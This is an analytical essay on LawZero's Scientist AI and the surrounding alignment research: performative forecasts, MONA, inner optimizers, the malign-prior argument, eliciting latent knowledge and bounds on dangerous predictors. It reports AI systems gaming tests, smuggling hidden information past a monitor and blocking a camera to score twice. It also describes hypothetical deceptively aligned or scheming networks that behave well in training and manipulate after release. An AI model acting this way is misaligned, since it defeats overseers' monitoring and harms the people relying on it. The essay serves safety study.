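Bengio and colleagues give an example in which forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. A marker starts at zero on a number line and repeatedly moves one step left or right. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast of that chance, within limits of 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a Predictor could steer the marker without losing accuracy.

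Swapping left and right in both the marker's movements and the published forecasts is an admissible reshuffling. An invariant Predictor that forecasts a 75% chance of moving right at −2 must therefore forecast a 25% chance of moving right at +2. At zero, it must forecast 50%. This rules out steering toward +5, which requires a push to the right at both −2 and +2.

The condition still permits some forms of control, as the table shows. The distances follow from the rules of the walk.

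| Forecasting rule | Forecast of a move right at −2, 0 and +2 | Invariant? | Typical position after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% | Yes | About 80 steps from zero |
| Steer toward +5 | 75%, 75%, 75% | No | Close to +5 |
| Hold at zero | 75%, 50%, 25% | Yes | About 1 step from zero |
| Push away from zero | 25%, 50%, 75% | Yes | About 5,000 steps from zero, on either side |

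Bengio and colleagues point out the third case themselves. Zero is its own mirror image, so the symmetry does not prevent a Predictor from aiming for it. If zero stood for the present state of some institution, such a Predictor could keep the institution from changing. The last rule also treats left and right alike, yet it drives the marker to an extreme. Invariance alone excludes neither rule, but training toward the posterior would exclude both, because the posterior in this example is 50% at every position.

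More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the marker moves around a ring from a starting point shifted by a random number. Reshuffling that number can swap any position with any other, so an invariant Predictor can't steer the marker toward a chosen spot.

### What else satisfies the condition

Invariance protects people only if the Predictor is also accurate. A Predictor that answers 30% to every question is perfectly invariant, but a guardrail that relied on it would let everything through, because the Predictor would give a disaster the same probability whether or not the system released an answer.

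The condition also depends on the prior. Swapping left and right was admissible in the random walk because the prior gave all published forecasts equal probability. If the prior had given more probability to forecasts that lean right, the swap would have changed the probabilities of events, and the condition would no longer have required the Predictor to treat the two directions alike. Bengio and colleagues expect a broad prior to have many symmetries, because it models future random events, such as coin tosses, as uniform and independent.

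If the past already determines a future event, no admissible reshuffling can change it. A Predictor can therefore be invariant and still be badly wrong about the date of the next eclipse. This matters little for eclipses, because forecasts can't influence them and errors about them still raise the loss.

Making the training process invariant may be harder than making the loss invariant. Developers can make the loss symmetric by giving questions about East and West equal weight. But a neural network learns the words "East" and "West" from different numbers of records and different kinds of sentences, so an update that corrects its answer about one town may not exactly mirror the update that corrects its answer about the other. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and difficult to certify from a system's answers, and they expect that they may eventually want to relax it.

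### Human control

Whether people stay in control of AI, the outcome that matters most to LawZero, is a difficult case for the mathematical condition. Suppose there is a 95% chance that people will still be in control in 2040. No admissible reshuffling can exchange all the futures with human control for all those without it, because the first group has a probability of 95% and the second only 5%. Even a 50% chance wouldn't be enough. LawZero also requires reshuffling to leave the causal model of the world fixed, so the two outcomes would have to be equally likely under every causal model and every possible past.

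A reshuffling can still exchange *some* of these futures. Suppose a draw from 20 equally likely tickets decides the future, and people lose control only if ticket 20 comes up. Swapping tickets 1 and 20 is admissible, so an invariant Predictor must give "people lose control" the same probability as "ticket 1 comes up". If it assigned 1% to the first and 5% to the second, it would fail the test. The condition can therefore, in principle, detect a Predictor that understates the probability of people losing control.

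In reality, a "ticket" would be a pattern of chance events so detailed that nobody could describe it in a question of reasonable length. The condition compares only questions that the Predictor can receive, and LawZero limits their length. Bengio and colleagues say the protection grows with the number of equally probable alternatives that such questions can describe. They call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

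So the mathematical condition works best for outcomes that differ only by something like a coin toss, and it may constrain very little when the outcomes are as different as keeping and losing control. The informal condition avoids this gap because it forbids rewarding a Predictor for either outcome, however probable each is. But it covers only explicit signals in the training procedure, so developers who follow it completely still need a separate argument that training won't favour dangerous networks by accident. LawZero's bound on dangerous Predictors is meant to provide that argument.

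### Short-sighted training

Other researchers have tried to make AI systems safer by limiting which consequences count in training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each action without counting the rewards for later actions. Instead, an overseer adds a bonus for actions that seem likely to be useful later.

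In one MONA experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets a reward if the tests are correct and another if its program passes them. Suppose thorough tests earn 1 point and lead to 0.6 points for the program, while trivial tests earn 1 point and lead to a full point. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds these rewards, so trivial tests score higher, 2 points to 1.6. MONA leaves out the later reward when training the test-writing step. If the overseer adds 0.5 points for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones, thorough tests score higher, 1.5 to 1.1.

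In the first experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that almost any program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs. In two other experiments, MONA prevented unwanted behavior that ordinary training produced. With ordinary training, a model that reviewed loan applications learned to get hidden information about applicants' nationality past a monitor, and a simple agent moving blocks on a grid learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

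Farquhar and colleagues explain these results with a *causal influence diagram*, which uses arrows to show how a decision, the events that follow and the score affect one another. A system has an incentive to control an event if controlling it directly could raise the system's score. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later situations and rewards, and that MONA removes this incentive because no arrow leads from those situations and rewards to the score for the current action.

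In the same kind of diagram, a bank forecast can affect its score through two paths. It can match the facts better, or it can change the facts by changing what depositors do. LawZero wants to keep the first path and cut the second. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle also cuts the second path, by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. Fornasiere and colleagues borrow from this work for their questions about releasing a given forecast, and say that answering such questions accurately remains an open problem.

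Cutting off later rewards isn't enough for a forecaster if the consequences arrive quickly. If a newspaper prints a forecast in the morning and depositors panic by noon, a system scored that afternoon would still gain by forecasting a bank run, so LawZero's condition has to exclude immediate effects as well as distant ones. MONA has a similar weakness, because an agent still gains by misleading the overseer about its current action. The method therefore can't stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear.

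The *MONA* experiments also support LawZero's insistence on keeping outcomes out of the training signal. Farquhar and colleagues found that when the overseer's approval depended on what had happened, the unwanted strategies could return, even though training still ignored later rewards. Their evidence comes from small tasks, two of which had only two steps and used a language model from 2024. They also trained agents to act, rather than training a network toward a posterior.

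LawZero says that the Predictor has "no incentive to influence what happens next as a consequence of its predictions". If "incentive" means something that training rewards, the condition could make this true. It is harder to establish that the network has no tendency to influence what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent may pursue a plan that their method doesn't reward, for example because developers gave it a character that favours such plans. Hudson's experiments with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate users also suggest that removing an incentive may be a slow way to remove a habit. LawZero avoids some inherited habits by starting from random weights instead of a pretrained language model. But a commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best fits past data might itself reason about how to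 achieve goals, because such reasoning is so general.

### Retraining on a world shaped by earlier answers

LawZero's condition applies to one training run on a fixed dataset. Developers may later record what happened after the Predictor gave its answers, add those records to the data and train a successor. In principle, a series of such runs could bring back the feedback that each run excludes.

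In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) show how this can happen with ordinary language models. They gave a model with four billion parameters 1,000 puzzles in each of three areas: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers and pushing boxes through a maze. A program checked the answers and kept the valid ones. If several generations of the model had solved the same puzzle, the program kept the shortest plan. They then trained the next generation to imitate the saved answers, including the reasoning, and repeated the process five times.

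By the fifth generation, the number of solved puzzles had risen by 196% for the blocks and the maze and by 401% for the rovers. Most of the original model's block-stacking plans had 20 steps or fewer, while the fifth generation found many plans of up to 35. The puzzles stayed the same throughout, so these figures measure improvement on familiar tasks. But the model learned only from its own earlier successes, and later generations solved puzzles that earlier ones couldn't.

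Every round used the plain loss for predicting the next word, with no explicit reward for good plans. Corrêa and colleagues prove that the process is nonetheless a special case of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes each answer more likely in proportion to its reward. If valid answers get a reward of 1 and invalid ones get 0, the invalid answers have no effect, so REINFORCE changes the model in the same way as deleting them and training the model to imitate the rest. The equivalence also holds for answers from earlier generations if their weights are adjusted.

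In ordinary use, people do the selecting when they post answers they like, and developers then collect those answers from the web. Corrêa and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's training data included text that users had made with GPT-3 and chosen to share. They warn that users' choices act as a reward that nobody designed and that could work against a model's safety training.

The Predictor should be less vulnerable to this because it doesn't learn to imitate its predecessors. If an earlier system released a forecast of 10%, the new dataset records that, and the new Predictor has to explain it along with what followed. So saving the forecasts that people liked doesn't directly make the new Predictor more likely to repeat them.

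Selective recording can still distort the evidence. Suppose the system gives 100 firms a 20% chance of failing, and 20 of them fail. If people record every failure but only a quarter of the survivors, the new dataset will contain 20 failures and 20 survivors, and a successor that doesn't correct for this will put the risk at 50%. Publishing that figure could frighten lenders and cause more failures, which would then enter the next dataset. LawZero's mathematical framework includes the process that determines which facts get recorded, so the exact posterior could account for failures being recorded more often than survivals. An approximate Predictor would have to learn to do the same.

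This loop can make errors worse without giving anyone a reason to cause bankruptcies. A loop that selects *Predictors* comes closer to what LawZero wants to forbid. Suppose two companies sell forecasting systems, and in the bank example one publishes 10% and the other 98%. Both forecasts match the chances they create, but the second scores better. Customers who compare records will see the system that causes bank runs as more accurate. If they buy it, and its developers use the same methods for the next version, customers will have rewarded the system for its effects even though every training run met LawZero's condition.

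To close this gap, the condition would have to cover the whole series of Predictors, including people's decisions about which methods to keep. Those decisions happen outside the network. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends independent verification and operational controls alongside the Scientist AI, and these could help there. Developers could also compare candidates only on questions whose answers earlier forecasts couldn't have influenced, such as newly discovered records of old events. But if banks, hospitals and governments came to act on forecasts, recent events that the forecasts hadn't influenced would become harder to find.

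## Whether a goal-directed process could arise inside the predictor

LawZero's conditions limit what training rewards, but they don't determine how the resulting network computes its answers. Two networks can give the same answer to every training question even if one of them runs a search with an aim of its own. Both get the same score, so LawZero needs another reason to expect training to produce the harmless one.

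### Inner optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when a trained network would itself be an optimizer. Training searches through settings of the network's weights. If the resulting network also searches, for example through possible plans, it contains a second optimizer, which they call a *mesa-optimizer* and others call an *inner optimizer*. The two searches can have different objectives because training checks only the network's answers. The inner search could have any objective that produces good answers to the training questions.

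Learning to predict can favour searches of this kind. A network can better predict a grandmaster's next move if it can work out which moves are good, and a burglar's actions if it can work out how to get into the house. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a related worry, that a system trained on human data could play a malicious character. In these cases the network uses search to model somebody else's planning. This becomes dangerous if the network starts using the same search to choose its own answers based on the effects they would have.

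Hubinger and colleagues single out *deceptive alignment* as particularly concerning. In this case, the inner optimizer has its own objective but models the training objective well enough to satisfy it as a means to an end. For example, a network's inner search might aim to cause a bank run. During training, an inaccurate answer would cause the training algorithm to change the weights that encode this aim, so the search would select accurate answers, and the network's loss on the training records would be the same as an honest network's. After release, the search would select whatever answers would frighten depositors.

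One objection is that training changes weights a little at a time, so it would have to pass through clumsier versions of this network first. Suppose one of them misclassified one training question in 1,000 as a real one, and answered 10% where the evidence supported 50%. Each error would add 0.51 to the expected log-likelihood penalty, or about 0.0005 per question on average. An honest network would avoid this small added penalty, so training would tend to weaken whatever caused the errors.

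But a network might learn general planning in order to predict people, and apply it to its own answers only once it could do so without mistakes. Training would then have no earlier mistakes to correct. Both accounts are plausible, and choosing between them requires evidence about what networks learn.

### Searches found in trained networks

Networks trained to predict can learn to optimize, at least on a small scale. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They gave the networks a few input-output pairs related by a hidden linear rule, then asked for the output for a new input. The rule changed from problem to problem, so the networks couldn't memorize it.

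Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the new input is 3. You can find the rule by starting with a multiplier of zero and taking one step of gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. With a step size of 0.2, the multiplier becomes 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, and the prediction is 6. A simplified transformer layer can do the same calculation in a different order. It multiplies the new input by each old input, weights the old outputs by the results, and adds them up, which gives 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a layer can take such a step, and found that layers trained on problems like this one did almost the same thing. Their follow-up, *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023), found similar calculations in networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence.

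The networks' weights stayed fixed during these calculations, so the optimization took place while the networks were answering. It only improved the fit between a rule and the examples in the network's input. Because these inner optimizers had an epistemic target, a Predictor containing many of them would be no cause for alarm.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues found something closer to planning in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. This network learns to predict the moves that a slower search would choose. In positions where it had found a single best line of play, a simple test of its internal activity identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The network had therefore learned to consider future moves within a single pass, though no one programmed it to.

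Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, reports a similar result for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it completed the rhyme with "rabbit". Internal features associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They also inserted a planned word of their own choice in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

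This shows that the model chose a word in advance and then wrote toward it, so the objection that a next-word predictor can't plan ahead is wrong. However, the model was planning its own text, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it chose "rabbit" for its effect on a reader. Claude 3.5 Haiku also isn't a clean example of a predictor, because Anthropic trained it further as a chat assistant after it learned to predict text.

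The experiments therefore make one part of the worry more credible, because they show that training for accuracy can produce search and look-ahead, which a system would need to steer events. But none of these networks directed its search at the consequences of its predictions being believed, and none was trained toward a Bayesian posterior on contextualized data.

### Agents inside the posterior

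Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that even the exact posterior could be dangerous, not just a network that departs from it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail. It concerns the *Solomonoff prior*, which treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. LawZero favours a computable relative of this prior.

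The argument goes as follows:

1. Some very short programs generate whole universes. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify one in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Those beings may work out that people in other universes use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions.
3. They could then arrange for some part of their universe to reproduce the data those people see. The program that generates their universe would predict the data well and gain posterior weight.
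4. At an important moment, they could change the pattern so that the prediction led to a decision they wanted.

A program that just simulates our universe would also predict the data, but it needs extra bits to pick out one camera on one planet. The beings in the argument look for decisions worth influencing, so their program might encode some of that information in fewer bits. If their program were 10 bits shorter overall, it would have 1,024 times the weight of the other and about 99.9% of the two programs' combined posterior probability.

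Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then turns malicious need not be longer than one that stays honest, because the change follows from what the beings decide to do and nobody has to write it into the program. Similarly, a program that simulates Earth needs no extra line to make an election happen.

A harder problem for the beings is that they can't see which part of their universe the program reads out. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that they could only guess, however intelligent they were. Christiano answered that a program that reads a camera on Earth also has to specify what it reads. The beings could try many possible channels at once, and only some of these need to be easier to specify than the camera. They could also try only rarely, since acting with a probability of 1% would reduce their weight by only about 7 bits.

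The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that no computer program can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate the people who use the prior. They might simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such an approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that has to generate galaxies before it makes a prediction is extremely slow. A commenter replies that influencing a process doesn't require simulating it in full. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can work out which signals the government trusts without building a copy of it.

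In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes taking the argument more seriously after realizing that Solomonoff induction models the predictor as outside the world it predicts. It can therefore assign a low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors, which could favour explanations in which somebody arranged the data. But Wyeth also lists many conditions for the beings to succeed. Their universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and they must care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

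Solomonoff induction also has a guaranteed limit on its total prediction error compared with any computable predictor. This limit is reassuring about average accuracy, but much less so about a single decision. Suppose a malign program has 99.9% of the posterior and an honest one has the rest. On one critical question, the malign program gives a disaster a 1% chance and the honest program gives it 99%, so the combined forecast is 1.1%. Even if the disaster then happens, the malign program keeps 91% of the posterior. If the question concerned an option that nobody took, the malign program would keep its full 99.9%.

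No neural network could run a program that simulates a universe, so Christiano's scenario can't literally happen inside the Predictor. It matters to LawZero because it differs from the earlier saboteur example. There, the posterior predicts the saboteur's harms. In Christiano's argument, the agent itself produces the predictions, including those of harm, so the guardrail might not become more cautious. Bengio and colleagues say that people could detect an explanation involving a malicious agent by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. This might help in both cases if the network can put the explanation into words.

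*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* contends that the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. If so, choosing a different prior may not avoid the problem. More accurate training wouldn't help either, since it would bring the network closer to the corrupted posterior.

### LawZero's bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could do serious harm only if its errors followed a particular pattern, whatever caused them, and that training is unlikely to end with such a Predictor. They don't try to prove that no inner optimizer will form.

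Designers name a harmful event, *H*, and compare two policies, one that releases the Predictor's answers whenever the guardrail allows and one that never releases an answer. The Predictor is *dangerous* if the log-odds of *H* are higher under the first policy than under the second by more than a chosen limit, *A*_safe. For example, if the odds of *H* are 1 to 999 with no answers and the limit is log 2, a Predictor is dangerous if its answers raise the odds above 2 to 999.

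The next step sorts all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, groups whose training loss is nearly the same. The theorem uses two quantities:

- *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band when the weights are random, before training.
- *C*_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of a band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

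In each band, the dangerous fraction starts at *R*_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most *C*_bad. So at any later step, at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell of the Predictors in each band are dangerous. The overall probability is an average over the bands, weighted by the chance that training has reached each one. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the same bound applies to the overall probability.

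Suppose one Predictor in a million is dangerous in a low-loss band and one in 10 million in a high-loss band, and training can make these fractions at most 50 times larger. Then *R*_shell is one in a million and the bound is 50 in a million. If 90% of training runs have reached the low-loss band, the actual probability is at most 45.5 in a million.

Training selects very strongly for accuracy. Hardly any network with random weights predicts well, so almost every property of a trained network is far more common after training than before it. The bands remove this effect by limiting the comparison to networks with the same loss. The remaining question is whether training favours dangerous networks over *equally accurate* harmless ones.

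Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once *C*_bad is assumed to exist, so the claim that needs support is that *C*_bad and *R*_shell are both small. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small *C*_bad, because training gets no signal that points toward harm, but it doesn't rule out accidental links between danger and lower loss. If networks that learn to plan reduce their loss faster than others, and planners are also more often dangerous, training could favour dangerous networks without rewarding danger. If *R*_shell were one in a billion and *C*_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1 and would exclude nothing.

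The theorem also uses the exact posterior to measure harm. If something like Christiano's agents had corrupted that posterior, a Predictor that copied it perfectly could still count as safe.

LawZero offers a simpler result for readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded deployment becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. This still requires the guardrail to keep the *total* risk low when it uses the posterior. A thousand releases that each add 0.01 to the log-odds of harm could add 10 in total, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. LawZero's accuracy assumption also allows errors on a shrinking share of questions. A system that answers 10 million questions a day and is badly wrong on one in a million makes ten such errors a day, and a hidden optimizer would need only a few well-chosen ones.

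### Ten thousand errors

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small *R*_shell might be with a hypothetical guardrail that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Gradually driving 100 healthy users into severe illness might take 100 harmful replies to each, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

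They point out that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, a 1% rate for each error barely constrains the fraction of Predictors that make all the errors. If the same 1% make every error, that fraction is 1%, which is 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁸ times what it would be if the errors were independent.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about combining safety methods. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. That chance rises to 10% if they fail under exactly the same conditions.

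A single network's errors are likely to be correlated because it uses the same weights to judge all 10,000 replies. One mistaken rule, such as "a warm and patient reply is harmless", could make it approve every one of them. If one Predictor in a million had learned that rule, the fraction that made all the errors would be at least one in a million, since the errors wouldn't need separate causes. An inner optimizer would be another shared cause of errors.

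In some cases, ignorance alone is enough to make a Predictor dangerous. A network that has learned nothing puts the chance of harm close to 50% whether or not the chatbot sends a reply. The guardrail finds almost no difference between the two probabilities, so it approves everything. If the chatbot is harmful when nothing blocks it, nearly every untrained Predictor is dangerous. *R*_shell would then be close to 1, because it covers every band, including the ones where training starts. LawZero suggests in its appendix that starting near 50% makes dangerous misses less likely. That would be true if the guardrail blocked any reply with a high *absolute* probability of harm, but it uses the difference instead.

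The appendix also contains a sharper bound that avoids this difficulty. It gives each loss band its own limit and weights the limits by how likely training is to be in each band, so the untrained networks stop mattering once training has moved to other bands. Within a band, the limit is the exponential of the first three quantities below minus the fourth.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
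| *K*(*t*) | How well features that affect training, such as gradients, happen to pick out dangerous Predictors |
| *K*^μ | How much more common danger is among randomly initialized networks than in a neutral reference distribution |
| log *N* | How many different patterns of error would cause the harm |
| *d*Ψ | How rare those patterns are in the neutral reference distribution |

LawZero expects *d*Ψ to be far larger than the rest, because *d* is roughly the number of questions one could ask. In the simplest version of the calculation, a Predictor's error points in a random direction in a space with one dimension per question. Suppose there are a million dimensions and 10,000 of them matter for the harm. On average, 1% of the squared error falls on those 10,000. If a Predictor is dangerous only when at least 10% falls there, the formula gives a probability below 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰.

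Now suppose that shared weights make the answers rise and fall together, so that errors vary in only 100 independent ways, one of which matters for the harm. The average share is still 1% and the danger level 10%, but the same formula now gives a bound of about 1 in 1,400. The huge exponent came from treating a million answers as independent.

Bengio and colleagues concede a version of this point. They call a direction *flat* if a Predictor can change a lot along it while its loss barely changes. They write that the exponent "can collapse" if the errors that matter for harm lie along flat directions that many Predictors occupy. This could easily happen with rare questions. If one in a million training questions is critical, and each error adds 5 to the loss, getting every critical question wrong raises the average loss by only 0.000005.

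As a remedy, they would require training to give safety questions a substantial share of the weight. This helps if developers know which questions will matter. But even if safety questions in general get 1% of the weight, the particular conversations in which a chatbot slowly harms someone could still get almost none.

### Counting in the opposite direction

Researchers have used similar reasoning to argue that dangerous systems are *common*. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the possibility that an AI system will behave well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. One argument for expecting this is that a great many goals, such as making paperclips or proving theorems, would give a system a reason to behave well in training, while only a few are the goals its developers intended. If training selects more or less at random among goals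 that lead to good behaviour, it will probably produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers to 100 new yes-or-no questions, and only one is entirely correct. A network that fits its training data could give any of them. Yet trained networks often get most new questions right, so training doesn't pick at random from all the behaviours that fit the data.

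People who fear scheming reach the opposite conclusion from LawZero partly because they count goals, while LawZero counts patterns of answers. A pattern with 10,000 coordinated errors looks extraordinarily rare among patterns of answers, but a single goal combined with a capable search could produce all those errors. In a network, the amount of machinery needed for that goal and search matters more than the number of answers they affect.

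LawZero defines *R*_shell by counting actual networks, weighted by how often random initialization produces them. This is better than counting goals or answers because it would include any tendency of the network's structure to make some patterns more common. But LawZero's argument that *R*_shell is small relies on the number of possible questions, so Belrose and Pope's objection applies to it. Accounting for shared weights would require estimating *K*^μ, which nobody has done.

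The objection doesn't help those who expect scheming either. Their argument also assumes a system that already has some long-term goals, which is more plausible for a network trained by reinforcement learning to complete long tasks than for one trained only to match a posterior. LawZero has the better case on that point, though because of the difference in training and not because of the count.

### Getting a network to report what it knows

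If counting can't settle whether a Predictor is dangerous, asking the Predictor may not settle it either. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the image correctly, the system may have to work out that the diamond is gone. But when someone asks whether the diamond is still there, the system could answer yes, as a person watching the screen would.

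People can train the system on such questions only when they know the answer. In those cases, reporting the facts and reporting what people would believe give the same result, so both get the same training score. No one has found a general solution.

LawZero separates facts from reports, which addresses part of this problem because it lets people ask whether the diamond is there instead of what a guard would say. Bengio and colleagues also argue that if a rationale from the Explainer sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities of its statements will be inconsistent and the loss will be higher.

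They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution. A network may represent things that it can't express as statements, and an inner optimizer could generally give sensible explanations while shifting the answers to safety questions. They reply that any such optimizer would either be detectable from its explanations or have to keep making coordinated errors, which their theorem implies is improbable. The argument against a hidden optimizer therefore depends again on *C*_bad and *R*_shell.

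### Testing the bound

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim that *R*_shell is small. Developers would train many Predictors from different random starting weights and sort them by loss. Testers would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many would cast doubt on the claim. The paper doesn't report any such test, and it lists falsification protocols for specific threats as future work.

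The test would be better at detecting a high probability of dangerous Predictors than at confirming a tiny one. If 1,000 independent training runs produced no dangerous Predictor, and the testers could reliably recognize one, they could be 95% confident only that the chance was below about 0.3% per run. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million such runs. Deliberate searches for dangerous Predictors can show that some exist without showing what fraction of the band they make up.

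*R*_shell itself is harder to measure because it concerns random networks that happen to have a low loss, and drawing starting weights at random would practically never produce one. LawZero suggests using methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level, or *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which adds noise to training so that it explores many networks with a similar loss. These methods could miss rare regions, just as the samplers described earlier can miss a good explanation.

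A more practical test concerning *C*_bad would be to take networks with nearly equal loss and check whether their gradients, or other features available to the training process, predict which ones underestimate harm. A strong link would suggest that training can favour dangerous networks by accident. Researchers could do thousands of runs with small models, but these might be too simple to contain the kind of planning that makes people worry about large ones.

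## Where choices enter a system built on inference

Even if tests showed that a Predictor contained no hidden planner, the system around it would still have to make choices. Exact inference wouldn't require any, because it uses Bayes' rule to score every hypothesis against all the data. A real system has time to score only a few hypotheses, and it has to pick them before their usefulness is known.

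| Choice | Example | Who or what makes it in the Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which hypotheses to consider | Aphids or root rot as the cause of a wilted plant | The Explainer |
| How many calculations to run | Averaging over 10 sets of explanations or over 10,000 | The scaffold |
| Which documents to fetch | A manual of plant diseases or last month's weather records | The scaffold, or a learned component that it calls |
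| Which experiments to run | Watering half the plants | People |

A system that chooses well gets better answers with the same amount of computation. Critics of the Scientist AI doubt that it can choose well without goals.

### The value of information and of computation

The *value of information* is how much better off a decision-maker expects to be if they learn something before deciding. Suppose a patient has a 9.2% chance of being ill. Untreated illness does 100 units of harm. Treatment prevents this, but its side effects do 15 units of harm. Without more information, it's best not to treat, and the expected harm is 9.2 units. A perfect second test would let the doctor treat only if the patient is ill, which lowers the expected harm to 9.2% of 15, or 1.4 units. The test is worth the difference, 7.8 units. If no treatment existed, the test would be worth nothing, because it couldn't change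 what the doctor does.

This calculation uses a world target, the harm to the patient. But we can also measure the test's value by how much it reduces the expected squared error of a forecast. That error is 0.083 now and would be zero after a perfect test, so the test is worth 0.083 whether or not a treatment exists. A program can therefore rank sources of information without any preference about the patient's health.

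The *value of computation* is the same idea applied to calculations, which add no data but can bring an answer closer to what the data already imply. Suppose a system gives a mathematical conjecture a 60% chance of being true, so its expected squared error is 0.24. One calculation has a 50% chance of settling the question and otherwise changes nothing, so it would lower the expected error to 0.12. Another would move the estimate to either 70% or 50%, with equal chances, and lower the expected error only to 0.23. If each calculation takes a minute, and spending that minute on other waiting questions would reduce expected error by 0.02, only the first calculation is worth running.

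Somebody has to decide how heavily to penalise computing time, and a developer might set a lower penalty for paying customers. This preference is about how to spend computing time and doesn't make the system favour one answer over another.

Accuracy becomes a riskier criterion when the available actions can change the facts. In the lawn example, disconnecting the sprinkler would cut the average error from 0.075 to 0.020, and a rain gauge would cut it to zero. If the gauge costs the equivalent of 0.03 and disconnecting the sprinkler is free, the net gain is 0.045 for the gauge and 0.055 for the disconnection, so a program that maximizes accuracy net of cost will disconnect the sprinkler. Choosing among calculations doesn't create this problem, and looking up a stored document hardly does, but choosing among experiments can. Safety therefore depends on the available actions as well as the target.

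### The debate about tool AI

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that powerful AI could take the form of a *tool*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Nothing in this process favors tricking anyone into taking that route. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result, so developers could make a system safer by leaving out the last step.

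Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that much of the difficulty lies in the calculation. No program can check every possible plan, so the plan it finds depends partly on which plans its search can easily generate. Proving that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves took 15 years, and finding a program that could solve any position in 20 took another 15. People managed this by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new software. A tool that could outdo them would need to do similar original research, which involves deciding what to investigate.

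Displaying the result is also difficult. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people may be unable to check it. Developers could reward the tool for giving explanations that people understand, but it would then have to predict how people will react and choose its words accordingly. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and near, because it predicts that the patient will despair and die, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

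In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one defender of tools answers that this example describes an agent. A tool would find the answer in one step and decide how to present it in another, so it wouldn't choose the presentation to make the answer come true. But as the definition gets more specific, the writer becomes less confident that almost all powerful systems will be tools in this sense.

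Karnofsky's example of a tool, Google Maps, searches for the route that best serves the user, while the Predictor only estimates the probability of a statement it is given. Yudkowsky's objections therefore apply mainly to the Explainer, which has to invent things, and to using the Predictor to search for plans.

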